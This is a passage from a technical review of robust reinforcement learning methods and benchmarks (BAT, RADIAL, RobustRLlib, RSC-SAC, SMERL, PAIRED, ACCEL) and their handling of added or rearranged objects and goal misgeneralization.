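Another makes the new policy act in the edited states ŝ roughly as the old one did without the objects:

$$\mathcal{L}_p=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^{T}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_s(\cdot\mid \hat s)\bigr)+\max\bigl(|V(s)-V_s(\hat s)|-\alpha|V(s)|,\,0\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The total loss is L_o + βL_p, with β = 1 in the experiments.

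Exact copying could teach the agent to ignore the objects altogether, so the loss for edited states is deliberately loose. The policy π^T is a softened version of π, made by dividing the network's raw outputs by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. The experiments used T = 1.5, which changes a choice between two actions from 90% and 10% to about 81% and 19%. The loss also allows small changes in the critic's value. With α = 0.05 and an original value of 200, it doesn't penalise any new value between 190 and 210.

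In the second stage, the agent trains with PPO for another 8 million steps. Its games begin from a mixture of the normal start, five starts that the search ranked highest and five random ones. The objective is the average return over this mixture:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0^e\sim S_0^e}\bigl[J(\pi;\,P_0,\,s_0^a,\,s_0^e)\bigr]$$

Wang and Liu state the problem as a worst case over arrangements, but BAT maximises an average over a short list of starts, half of them chosen because they looked bad for the original agent.

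### Is the first stage necessary?

Wang and Liu did not try the fine-tuning without the supervised stage, so their tests don't show that it would have stalled. The varied-start agents learned to cope with extra objects without one. The mixture of starts helps because an agent that earns no reward in a cluttered kitchen can still earn some in a bare one, and some of what it learns there may carry over to the cluttered one.

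Stalling also depends on how training rewards the agent. Carroll and colleagues added small bonuses for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup is cooking, and taking out the soup, then reduced them steadily to zero during training. Without the bonuses, an agent earns nothing until it has served a whole soup. Restoring them during fine-tuning might be enough to get a stuck agent moving, and it would be simpler than BAT's first stage.

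BAT's lead over varied starts may also come from longer training. BAT agents trained for 18 million steps, 10 million before the method was applied and 8 million after. Wang and Liu don't say how long the varied-start training lasted. If it was 10 million steps, the BAT agents had 80% more training. The order of training may also matter, since BAT agents mastered the normal kitchen before they encountered any clutter.

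BAT surprisingly also improved scores from the normal start, which has none of the extra objects. Self-play agents reached 418 points after BAT, against 374 after further ordinary training, and the gain appeared in all six kitchens. Longer training alone can't explain the gain, because the comparison agents also trained for longer. Unusual starts may help an agent discover better ways to run the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues found something similar when they began training games from states recorded in earlier games between different agents. With the same total amount of training, the self-play score rose from 214 to 269 in Coordination Ring and from 163 to 184 in another kitchen, Counter Circuit. In three other kitchens it changed by no more than a point.

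But Wang and Liu's varied-start agents, which trained on the same starts as BAT, averaged only 368 from the normal start. When Knott and colleagues began training games from states in recorded human play, their agents passed more robustness tests, but the agents' ordinary reward with simulated human partners stayed the same or fell. Varied starts don't reliably raise the normal score, so some of BAT's gain probably comes from the supervised stage, the longer training or the order of the two.

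### Had the agents practised on the test starts?

The BAT and varied-start agents trained on ten altered starts in each kitchen and were then tested on altered starts of the same kind. Wang and Liu don't report how many of the test starts had already appeared in training. If many had, the scores would partly measure memorization.

Random test starts should rarely repeat a training start exactly. If every random start in the earlier kitchen puts an onion or a dish on each of three of the ten free counters, there are 960 possible starts, and five training starts cover only about 0.5% of them. Individual placements are much more likely to be familiar. A given object in a given place, such as an onion on the corner counter, has a 15% chance of being in one random start and a 56% chance of being in at least one of five. A typical test start is therefore a new combination of partly familiar changes.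 Coping with new combinations is useful, but it is easier than coping with an object in a place where the agent has never dealt with it.

It is harder to tell whether the chosen starts were new to the BAT agents. Five of the ten highest-ranked starts for the original agent were used in training, so half of the test starts would have been familiar if Wang and Liu had reused those ten. They appear to have run a new search for each trained agent, because they contrast the chosen starts with random ones that don't depend on the agent. A new search could still have returned some of the training starts, but it probably returned few. BAT agents scored considerably lower from the chosen starts (164) than from random ones (249), and practice should have had the opposite effect.

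Overlap therefore probably doesn't account for most of the improvement, but it does put RADIAL and further self-play at a disadvantage, because their agents had never started a game with an extra object. The comparison between BAT and varied starts is fairer because both used the same list. A cleaner test would keep some counters bare in every training start and place test objects only on those counters, or train with onions and test with dishes.

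### Is robust training really unsuitable?

Wang and Liu conclude that existing robust reinforcement learning algorithms "may not be suitable" for changes of this kind, because RADIAL agents scored far lower than BAT agents everywhere, and about a third lower than further-trained self-play agents from the normal start.

RADIAL helped more than that verdict suggests, though the verdict is fair on RADIAL as a remedy. From chosen starts, its agents beat the further-trained self-play agents in five of the six kitchens and averaged 44 points to their 18. Four of those five leads are well outside the standard errors, but the lead in Matrix is too small to mean much. RADIAL did clearly worse in the sixth kitchen, Double Rings.

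This result does not follow from RADIAL's guarantee. RADIAL training limits the effect of small input noise, and Wang and Liu trained for noise of up to 1/255. That size makes sense for images, where 1/255 is the smallest step in pixel brightness. In the kitchen, an added onion changes an input by 255 times that amount. Any protection must be a side effect of the training, perhaps because it produces a network whose output generally changes less when its input does.

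Part of RADIAL's lead may also come from a weakness in the search. If RADIAL makes the policy respond less to small changes, it also shrinks the derivatives that the search uses to rank objects, and the search may then miss starts that are just as harmful. In Cross, RADIAL agents scored slightly higher from chosen starts (51) than from random ones (48). From random starts, which don't depend on derivatives, RADIAL had a smaller lead over further self-play, 64 points to 46, and scored higher in four of the six kitchens.

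*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, the paper that introduced RADIAL, lists robustness to changing environment conditions among the problems the method does not address. Its experiments are consistent with this. Agents trained on 200 levels of three computer-generated games, then played new levels without any input noise. The ordinary and RADIAL agents both averaged about 26.1 points on new levels of Fruitbot and 6.7 on new levels of CoinRun, while in Jumper the ordinary agents did slightly better, averaging 4.2 against 3.9. RADIAL agents' scores dropped less between training levels and new levels, but only because they scored lower on the training levels in all three games.

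These levels differ in much more than the arrangement of objects, so the result doesn't contradict the one from the kitchen. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* reports that ordinary agents handled changes in brightness and rotation better than RADIAL agents. That doesn't contradict the kitchen result either, because a side effect can easily help with one kind of change and hurt with another.

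The larger problem with the conclusion is that RADIAL was the only robust method tested. Wang and Liu chose it to represent the whole field, but it guards against false observations. They didn't test an agent trained for worst-case dynamics, or one trained with an opponent that pushes it or takes over its actions. Training with an opponent would have been the most interesting comparison, because the opponent can leave real clutter on the counters during training, which RADIAL never does. The experiment shows that robustness to small input noise is a poor substitute for practice with extra objects, but not whether the same is true of other kinds of robust training.

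### Extra objects are not moved objects

Wang and Liu tested only the effect of adding objects to their kitchens. In *EnvTrap* (2026), an adversary may move the objects in a robot's scene but may not add or remove any, and the task must remain feasible. The adversary succeeds if the robot's behaviour was safe in the original scene but is hazardous in the rearranged one.

BAT might not transfer well to problems where the objects the agent needs have moved. Its first stage teaches the agent to act in the altered kitchen much as it did in the normal one, which is a sensible start when the new object is irrelevant and the pots, dispensers and serving counter haven't moved. But if someone has moved the bowl that a robot is supposed to pick up, the first stage would train the arm to reach for the bowl's old position, and the fine-tuning would have to undo that before it could teach anything useful.

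## Do robust methods help in manipulation, driving and locomotion tests?

The kitchen experiment included only one robust method, but tests on simulated robots and vehicles cover many more. Most of these tests change the physics and leave every object in its usual place, but a few move a goal, combine familiar positions in new ways or put an obstacle in the robot's path.

### Twenty algorithms in altered physics

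The broadest comparison so far is RobustRLlib, a software library and benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. It contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones. The main experiment tested 14 of the robust algorithms and all 6 standard ones on tasks such as making a simulated robot run, moving through a maze, opening a door and driving a racing car. Some algorithms learned *online*, by acting in the simulator, and others *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded experience. Each algorithm produced five agents per task, and each agent then played 20 episodes in every altered version of its task without further learning.

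The main experiment had 220 altered versions, out of 273 in the whole benchmark, at four levels of severity. For a running robot, gravity was 10% stronger or weaker than normal at the first level and 40% at the fourth. Other versions changed the robot's proportions, the strength of its motors, the friction or the wind, and a few interfered with the agent's actions. None of them changed how the episode started. To compare tasks, Chen and colleagues converted the average return R̄ into a score:

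$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

On this scale, 0 is usually the return of an agent that acts at random, and 100 the return of an expert or another good agent. Robust algorithms averaged 10.3 points more than standard ones at the mildest level of change and 5.1 points more at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

Only part of this advantage comes from robust training, because some robust algorithms build on a better ordinary algorithm than others. Chen and colleagues also compared each robust algorithm with the one it extends. The online methods that change the learning process were 9.5 points ahead of the standard algorithms as a group, but only 5.5 points ahead of their own base algorithms. For online methods that change the training environment, the figures were 9.6 and 6.6. For offline methods, the difference from their base algorithms ranged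 from −0.1 to 3.8 points. The comparison with base algorithms may still overstate the benefit of ATLA, the method with a learned observation adversary, because it trained for about 5 million steps while the ordinary PPO agents trained for 2 million.

The mildest changes were also close to what some robust agents had trained on. One of the online methods, DR-SAC, applies domain randomization to *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. With DR-SAC, the running robots trained under gravity between 0.9 and 1.1 times its normal strength. The first test level used exactly those two limits, and the other levels went beyond them.

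### Strengths that the designers did not intend

A second set of tests compared types of disturbance on a one-legged hopping robot. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best when the dynamics changed, which it was designed to handle, and also when there were delays. ATLA-SA-PPO, which combines ATLA with the SA-MDP penalty and a memory of the last 100 steps, did best under altered observations. It also did best under altered actions, although its adversary interferes only with observations.

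Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method targets doesn't fully predict where it will do well. RADIAL's small, unplanned benefit in the kitchen is another example. A robust method may therefore help with moved objects even if its uncertainty set doesn't include them. But the hopping robot has no objects to handle, so its results can't show whether any of these methods would.

### A displaced goal, a door and a battery

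Chen and colleagues moved the goal 25 cm diagonally in Pusher, a task where a robot arm has to push an object to a goal. This lowered the score by about a quarter. Changes to the dynamics lowered it more, but those changes were very large, with parts of the arm having anywhere from 3% to 32 times their normal mass. When all the changes happened together, the agents scored less than half of what they did in the normal task.

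Chen and colleagues ran this test on only two algorithms, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL. RORL is an offline method that discourages large changes in its value estimates and policy around the recorded states. Chen and colleagues didn't test an ordinary agent for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether robust training reduced the loss in performance. They also didn't train an agent with the goal in its new place, so some of the loss may be because the new position makes the push harder.

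The benchmark also has a door-opening task for what Chen and colleagues call "semantic binding", in which the robot must not rely on a misleading link between features of the scene. This comparison is more relevant because it includes the online robust methods and their ordinary counterparts, but Chen and colleagues show the scores only in a bar chart. They name the best methods for dynamics, delays, observations and actions, but not for this task.

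They also tested a vision-language-action model, π0.5, on fitting a battery into a computer mouse with two robot arms. At the most severe levels, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33% when its camera images were blurred. The numerical size of a change was a poor guide to the damage. The blur changed the images by just 13%, while altered brightness changed them about seven times as much and did almost no harm.

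This experiment does not test robust reinforcement learning, because π0.5 learned the task from demonstrations. The mouse and battery also started in the same places every time. The scoring would not suit a test that moved them, because it measures how closely the robot's joints follow a recorded demonstration. A robot that correctly reached for a battery in a new place would lose points.

### Familiar positions in a new combination

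An earlier experiment by Ding and colleagues provides better evidence about object positions. They designed four driving tasks in CARLA and four manipulation tasks in Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms. In each task, two features of the scene are correlated during training but not during testing.

In Stack, a red cube and a green plate are on the same side of the table during training, either left or right, and on opposite sides in the test. In Door, the handle is low during training when the door is close to the robot and high when the door is far away, and the test reverses this. The agent has therefore encountered each position in training, but never the combinations used in the test.

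The policy receives the state as a list of numbers, 110 in Stack and 22 in Door, so the agent can observe the arrangement, unlike in Ding and colleagues' theorem about hidden causes. A single policy could therefore be optimal for both the old and the new arrangements, so a trained agent that fails has learned too narrow a rule.

Stack also comes close to meeting Wang and Liu's definition of an environmental state perturbation. The physics stays the same, and the arm could have carried the cube across the table itself. Door doesn't meet their definition, because the arm can't raise or lower the handle.

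### How RSC-SAC makes new combinations

Ding and colleagues tested a method of their own, RSC-SAC, which edits an agent's past experience to produce combinations that never occurred. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the normal environment and stores what happens: the state, its action, the reward and the next state.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored experience and selects a fraction β of it for editing.
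3. In each selected state, it picks one coordinate at random and replaces its value with the value from another stored state.
4. A learned model predicts what reward and next state would have followed from the edited state.
5. The agent learns from the edited and unedited experience together, using SAC.

Let sₜ be the state to edit and i the coordinate to replace. In step 3, the algorithm takes the new value from the stored state s_k with the highest ratio

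$$\frac{(s_t^i-s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j\neq i}(s_t^j-s_k^j)^2}$$

This favours a stored state that differs a lot in the chosen coordinate and little in the others. Suppose the cube is 10 cm left of the table's centre, the plate is 8 cm left, and the algorithm has to replace the plate's position. In stored state A, the cube is 11 cm left and the plate is 3 cm left. In stored state B, the cube is 10 cm right and the plate is 9 cm right.

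If the state contained only these two positions, A would have a ratio of 25 and B a ratio of about 0.7. The algorithm would choose A and move the plate 5 cm, which leaves it on the same side as the cube. But the other 108 coordinates also differ, and if they add 1,000 to both denominators, the ratios become 0.025 for A and 0.21 for B. The algorithm then takes the plate's position from B, and the edited state has the cube on the left and the plate on the right, as in the test. So whether the swap produces a useful new arrangement depends on the rest of the state and the units of its coordinates.

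The model in step 4 is necessary because the recorded next state still has the plate on the left. Without a new prediction, the agent would learn that the plate jumps back across the table. But a model that has only encountered the cube and plate on the same side might use the cube's position to predict the plate's. To discourage this, the model includes a causal graph G, a table of which inputs may influence which outputs, and training penalises unnecessary links:

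$$\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lVert r_t-\hat r_t\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert G\rVert_p$$

The first two terms measure the errors in the predicted state and reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a driving task where another car behaves aggressively in training and cautiously in the test, the full method scored 1.02, where 1 is the ordinary agent's score in the normal task. The score fell to 0.66 without the swapping rule, 0.51 without the graph and 0.41 without the model.

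Swapping one coordinate can also produce impossible states. For example, if the state lists the positions of the cube and the plate and the distance between them, changing only the plate's coordinate makes the listed distance wrong. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swaps can break real causal relationships. The method worked well when it edited 20% to 70% of the experience. Editing 1% gave no protection, and editing more than 80% lowered performance even in the normal environment.

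### Scores on Stack and Door

The table gives scores relative to the ordinary SAC agent's reward in the normal version of each task.

| Training | Stack, normal | Stack, changed | Door, normal | Door, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 1.00 | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.08 ± 0.07 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.86 | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.10 ± 0.13 |
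| ATLA | 0.88 | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.28 ± 0.19 |
| RSC-SAC | 1.04 | 0.77 ± 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.61 ± 0.17 |

The ordinary agent lost 74% of its reward on Stack and 92% on Door. Extra difficulty explains at most a small part of these losses. RSC-SAC earned 0.77 on Stack and 0.61 on Door in the same arrangements, so rewards at least that high were possible.

On Stack, none of the three existing robust methods scored clearly higher or lower than ordinary SAC. On Door, ATLA scored more than three times as high as SAC, though its results varied widely. ATLA may have protected the policy by accident.

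Over all eight tasks, the average score after the change was 0.40 for ordinary SAC, 0.39 for ATLA, 0.32 for uniform noise, 0.31 for Gaussian noise and 0.91 for RSC-SAC. In some driving tasks, the existing robust methods performed worse than ordinary SAC. In one of these tasks, pedestrians cross only on a green light in training but on a red light in the test. Ordinary SAC scored 0.81 after the change, while ATLA and the noise-trained agents scored between 0.47 and 0.61. ATLA and the noise-trained agents were already somewhat worse in the normal version, but they also lost a larger share of their score, between 31% and 40% compared with 19% for SAC.

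### Noise is not a worst case

The two noise-trained agents trained only with random noise added to the states, although Ding and colleagues describe them as solutions to a robust MDP. Their training didn't search an uncertainty set for the worst next state. The results therefore show that training with noise doesn't prepare an agent for a new arrangement, but provide little evidence about the worst-case updates that Mankowitz and colleagues or Queeney and colleagues use.

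Training with noise helped against noise. In Lift, where a robot arm must pick up a cube, Ding and colleagues tested agents with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. An agent trained with the same noise scored 0.96, compared with 0.77 for ordinary SAC. The main Lift test reversed the colours used in training, when the cube was green on the left side of the table and red on the right. In that test, ordinary SAC scored 0.58, the agent trained with uniform noise 0.51 and the one trained with Gaussian noise 0.31.

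ATLA was the only existing robust method in the comparison with a trained adversary. As in the kitchen experiment, no agent had trained against pushes or interference with its actions.

RSC-SAC also had an advantage in these tests, because Ding and colleagues designed both the method and the tasks, and the method's swaps create the kind of recombination that the tests use. Its swapping rule picks the stored value that differs most, whether or not that lowers the agent's return, so it doesn't search for a worst case. Its success is closer to that of the varied-start agents in the kitchen, which also practised on situations resembling the test.

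RSC-SAC's swaps only reuse values that the agent has already encountered, so they can put a plate on the opposite side from the cube, but not in a part of the table where no plate has ever been. Similarly, they could not create a bowl position 14 cm beyond the bowl's usual range.

### RSC in the larger benchmark

Chen and colleagues included two versions of Ding and colleagues' method in RobustRLlib. The offline version extends implicit Q-learning, an ordinary algorithm. The published averages imply that it scored 0.1 points less than implicit Q-learning, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less to 2.1 points more. The online version, RSC-SAC, is harder to judge because the gain of 5.5 points over base algorithms averages its result with those of two versions of ATLA.

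The offline result is consistent with the earlier success on Stack, because Chen and colleagues changed gravity, friction and similar properties, and recombining object positions gives an agent no practice with those. But it suggests that a method can protect an agent well against new combinations without making it more robust in general, just as the agents trained with noise could handle noise but not a new arrangement.

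The two versions of RSC-SAC may also behave differently on tasks like Stack. Ding and colleagues' version can edit any coordinate of the state, while Chen and colleagues describe theirs as editing only the variables that the learned graph marks as having no effect on the reward. The positions of the cube and the plate both affect the reward in Stack, so with an accurate graph Chen and colleagues' version would not edit them and would never put the two on opposite sides. It could still help with irrelevant features, such as the cube's colour in Lift.

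### Several solutions to one task

In *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020), Kumar, Kumar and colleagues proposed a different form of robustness. Their method, SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), trains an agent to solve one task in several ways. If an obstacle blocks one route, the agent can switch to another. The training environment never changes, so nobody has to guess where an obstacle might appear.

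The ideal set of policies Π̄ would solve

$$\max_{\bar\Pi}\;\min_{M'\in S_{\text{test}}}\;\max_{\pi\in\bar\Pi}\;R_{M'}(\pi)$$

Here R_M′(π) is the return of policy π in the changed environment M′. The agent commits to a set of policies and picks from it after the environment has changed, whereas in a robust MDP it commits to a single policy.

SMERL uses a single network with an extra input z, which labels the different solutions. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a value of z and keeps it until the end. A second network, the *discriminator*, estimates from the current state which value of z the agent is using. The agent's reward at each step is

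$$r+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[R_M(\pi)\ge R^*-\varepsilon\bigr]\,\bigl(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary reward, and the second is a bonus for visiting states that reveal which solution the agent is following. The discriminator's estimate of the probability of z in state s is q(z|s), p(z) is the probability of drawing that value of z, and α sets the size of the bonus. With five equally likely solutions, a state from which the discriminator gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 has a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, before multiplying by α. A state that doesn't help identify the solution has a bonus of zero.

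The agent receives the bonus only when its return is within ε of R\*, the best return an ordinary SAC agent achieved in the same environment. Without this condition, the agent could collect bonuses for behaviour that is distinctive but useless. In a changed environment, the agent tries each solution for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return.

### Which changes can alternative solutions handle?

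Kumar and colleagues define the set of changed environments for which this approach should work. Two conditions must hold for the best policy in the new environment:

- It loses at most ε compared with the best policy when used in the training environment.
- It follows the same paths, with the same probabilities, in both environments.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the optimal policies for these environments are all within ε of optimal in the training environment. Conversely, every deterministic policy within ε of optimal in the training environment is optimal in some environment in the set. An agent that had learned all of these policies would therefore have an optimal one for each environment in the set.

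For example, before the wall moved in the nine-cell grid, the direct route earned 8.1 and the detour through cells 1, 2 and 3 earned about 6.56. After the wall moves, the detour is still open and no route is shorter. If ε is at least 1.54, the changed grid meets both conditions, and an agent that had learned the detour could switch to it, whereas the robust MDP's policy got stuck.

Trying several learned solutions doesn't help, however, when the target moves. Suppose a robot has learned several ways to reach a bowl, and someone moves the bowl to the other end of the table. The best policy now reaches for the new position, but the same movements would have earned little reward in training, when the bowl was elsewhere. That policy fails the first condition unless ε is very large, so the robot's solutions all lead to the old position.

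Kumar and colleagues' formal problem also keeps the initial state distribution fixed, along with the states and actions. Only the dynamics and the reward can change, so an obstacle counts as a change in the dynamics. If the agent's input doesn't include the obstacle, the agent discovers it only when a route fails.

The SMERL experiments tested a simulated robot with an obstacle in its path, a force applied to one of its joints, or some of its motors disabled. In the reported results, SMERL outperformed earlier standard and robust reinforcement learning methods. The obstacle test is relevant to adding objects, but not to moving or swapping objects that the robot needs to handle.

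SMERL's protection also depends on having time to experiment. With five solutions, the robot needs up to five episodes in the changed environment to choose one, and some of those may end in a collision. This is reasonable if the change lasts, as with a new pillar, but if people leave a chair in a different place every morning, yesterday's trials may be of no use today.

### Do the standard benchmarks rearrange objects?

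RobustRLlib is one of several benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning. Two others that also evaluate robust algorithms are the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, or RRLS, and Robust-Gymnasium, which Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RobustGymnasium*, introduced with more than 60 tasks. Chen and colleagues compare what each benchmark evaluates:

| Benchmark | Robust algorithms | Parts of the MDP changed | Semantic changes |
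|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS | 4 | 2 of 4 | No |
| Robust-Gymnasium | 4 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| RobustRLlib | 17 | 4 of 4 | Yes |

The four parts are observations, actions, transitions, and rewards or costs. They do not include the initial state distribution, so a benchmark can cover all four without changing how an episode begins.

RRLS compares algorithms mainly under uncertain dynamics, so it offers little evidence about rearranged objects. Robust-Gymnasium covers far more, and its *Overview* lists uncertainty about the state, action, reward and environmental dynamics. Gu and colleagues use "state" to mean the state that the agent observes, which a sensor attack alters, rather than the starting arrangement. The tasks do include a robot kitchen and mazes, where a changed arrangement would be a natural test.

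In RobustRLlib, semantic changes include camera position, lighting, colour, blur and distracting objects as well as relocated goals and objects. A benchmark can therefore support semantic changes without moving any objects. An agent may cope with a darker room and still reach for the place where the bowl used to be, and an average over the whole category could hide that failure.

RobustRLlib already has a function that moves a named object or goal by a fixed distance. The published comparison used it only to move the goal in Pusher, for two algorithms. Chen and colleagues could use it on the object that the arm has to push, placing it outside its training range, and test all the online methods and their ordinary counterparts. Also testing an agent trained with the object in many places would show how much of any loss in performance was avoidable.

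## Does it help to let an adversary choose the arrangement?

Most of the adversaries described so far could push a robot or falsify its observations, but they couldn't choose where the bowl starts. An uncertainty set can also be a list of levels, like the set of two grids that would have solved the problem of the displaced wall. The adversary then picks a level before each episode without changing the physics, so the worst case includes moved objects. This approach is called *unsupervised environment design*. The designer specifies which features of a level can vary, such as the positions of walls and goals, and an algorithm chooses training levels to suit the agent's current abilities. Its success depends heavily on how the adversary is rewarded.

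### Lowest return or largest regret?

Suppose the best possible return is 10 in level A and 2 in level B. A policy that earns 2 in both levels has a worst-case return of 2, and no policy can do better because none can earn more than 2 in B. The policy is therefore optimal for the *minimax value* objective, which maximises the worst-case return, even though its return in A is 8 below the best possible. A policy that earns 10 in A and 2 in B has the same worst-case return, so the objective ranks the two policies equally.

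The *minimax regret* objective does. It minimises the largest regret over all levels, where regret is how far a policy's return falls below the best return achievable in the same level. The first policy's largest regret is 8, and the second's is 0.

The choice matters even more during training. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return will always choose B, where the agent has nothing left to learn, so the agent will never practise in A. If there is also an unsolvable level C, where every policy earns 0, the adversary will choose C instead. An adversary rewarded for the agent's regret will choose A, because it earns 8 points there and 0 in B or C.

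Minimax value can also rank the worse policy first. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two levels, where one policy earns 0 in both and another earns 100 and −1. Minimax value ranks the first policy higher because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. Maximising the average over random levels can favour policies that sometimes fail. In another example from the paper, such policies average 80, while one that succeeds in every level averages 75.

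Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret avoids both mistakes when the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either group. A policy that fails in a solvable level then has a regret at least as large as that gap, while a policy that succeeds in every solvable level always has a smaller regret. If such a policy exists, minimax regret will select one.

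The two objectives agree if the best possible return is the same in every level, because the lowest return then always comes with the largest regret. If the best returns differ by at most d and the agent can see the whole level, a policy that is optimal for minimax value has a regret of at most d in every level. This is because some policy earns the best return in every level, and the minimax value policy's worst-case return can't be lower than that policy's. In levels A and B, d is 8. In a kitchen where a stray onion lowers the best score from 300 to 280, d is 20, which is small compared with the scores, so minimax value would be a reasonable objective.

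### Two agents and a level builder

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), trains three networks: the *protagonist*, which is the agent the designer wants to use, an *antagonist* and an adversary that builds levels. In their maze experiments, each round of training goes as follows:

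1. The adversary places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents fail and the estimated regret is zero, so it has to build levels that the antagonist can solve. It also has a reason to start with easy levels if faster solutions score higher. For example, if the protagonist fails in both a short maze and a long one, and the antagonist scores 0.9 in the short maze and 0.6 in the long one, the adversary gets a higher reward for the short maze. Longer mazes become the better choice only once the protagonist has learned to solve the short ones.

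Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy is optimal for minimax regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together do as well as they can against the protagonist. The proof doesn't show that training will reach such an equilibrium.

A 2020 study compared PAIRED with random levels and with an adversary whose only objective was to lower the agent's return. Five agents from each method were tested ten times in mazes designed by people. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, agents trained against the return-lowering adversary in 10%, and agents trained on random levels in none. In another, called Maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. Random placement of blocks almost never produces long corridors, and the return-lowering adversary often made the goal unreachable.

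The adversary can inflate PAIRED's estimate by finding levels that happen to suit the antagonist. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that in a car-racing game this often led to simple tracks, which taught the protagonist little.

### Replaying and editing levels

Jiang and colleagues replaced the trained level builder with a search through random levels. Their method, *robust prioritized level replay*, keeps a list of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high. Each round begins with a random choice between exploring and practising:

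1. To explore, the algorithm generates a random level and lets the agent play it without learning from it. It adds the level to the list if the estimated regret is high enough.
2. To practise, it picks a level from the list, favouring high regret. The agent plays the level and learns from it, and the algorithm updates the regret estimate.

It may seem wasteful not to learn from the random levels, and an earlier version of the method did learn from them. But this pulls the agent towards policies that do well on average and away from minimax regret. Suppose a fraction p of the training levels come from the high-regret list, the rest are random, and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the agent's largest regret can exceed the smallest achievable value by up to

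$$2(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$$

With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.9, the excess is at most 0.2. With p = 0.5 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. Learning only from the list makes p equal to 1 and removes the excess.

Jiang and colleagues estimate regret without a second agent. One of their estimates averages how far the agent's results exceeded its critic's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero. Another subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return the agent has achieved in a given level.

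Random search becomes inefficient when interesting levels are rare. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) therefore introduced ACCEL, which adds a third step. After the agent practises on a level, ACCEL copies the level and makes a few random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited copy without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the copy to the list if its estimated regret is high.

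ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, which can be false. In the nine-cell grid, moving one wall raised the regret of the direct route from 0 to about 6.6. But ACCEL tests each edited level before using it, so when the assumption fails, the main harm is wasted search.

Parker-Holder and colleagues started ACCEL with empty rooms and let it edit the walls and the goal. After about 350 million steps, its agents solved nearly all of the unfamiliar test mazes, while agents trained with robust level replay solved fewer than 80%. Both figures leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. The test mazes had new walls as well as new goal positions, so they don't isolate the effect of moving an object.

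### The wrong goal in theory

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), is a study of the failure in which Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past the moved coin. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than a threshold C short of the best return for the right goal. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. A level with the coin in its usual place is non-distinguishing, so training there can't correct an agent that just runs to the right.

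Let a fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the test levels be distinguishing, with all the others non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem concerns training that maximises the average return, as domain randomization does. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal in the test and satisfies

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon,\qquad V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{test}})<\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{test}})-\beta C$$

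Here V is the average return for the right goal over the training levels Λ_train or the test levels Λ_test. The proof uses a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average training loss is at most α.

For example, suppose 0.5% of the training levels and all of the test levels are distinguishing, and C = 0.9. The policy loses at most 0.005 in training but more than 0.9 in the test. This agrees with the earlier bound on new starts, under which a training loss of 0.005 could grow to 1 because distinguishing levels are 200 times as common in the test. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the algorithm and the network.

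The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest maximum any policy can achieve, its average return in the test is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of levels. The proof again depends on uniform optimality. An agent that can see the whole level can in principle have zero regret in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum is 0 and the policy loses at most ε in each level. Its average loss over any mixture is therefore at most ε.

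The theorems don't show that minimax regret is easier to achieve. In the second theorem, ε limits the loss in every level, which is a much stricter requirement than the first theorem's limit on average loss. The second theorem also applies only to levels the adversary can choose, and assumes the reward is correct in all of them.

### Three worlds with misleading training levels

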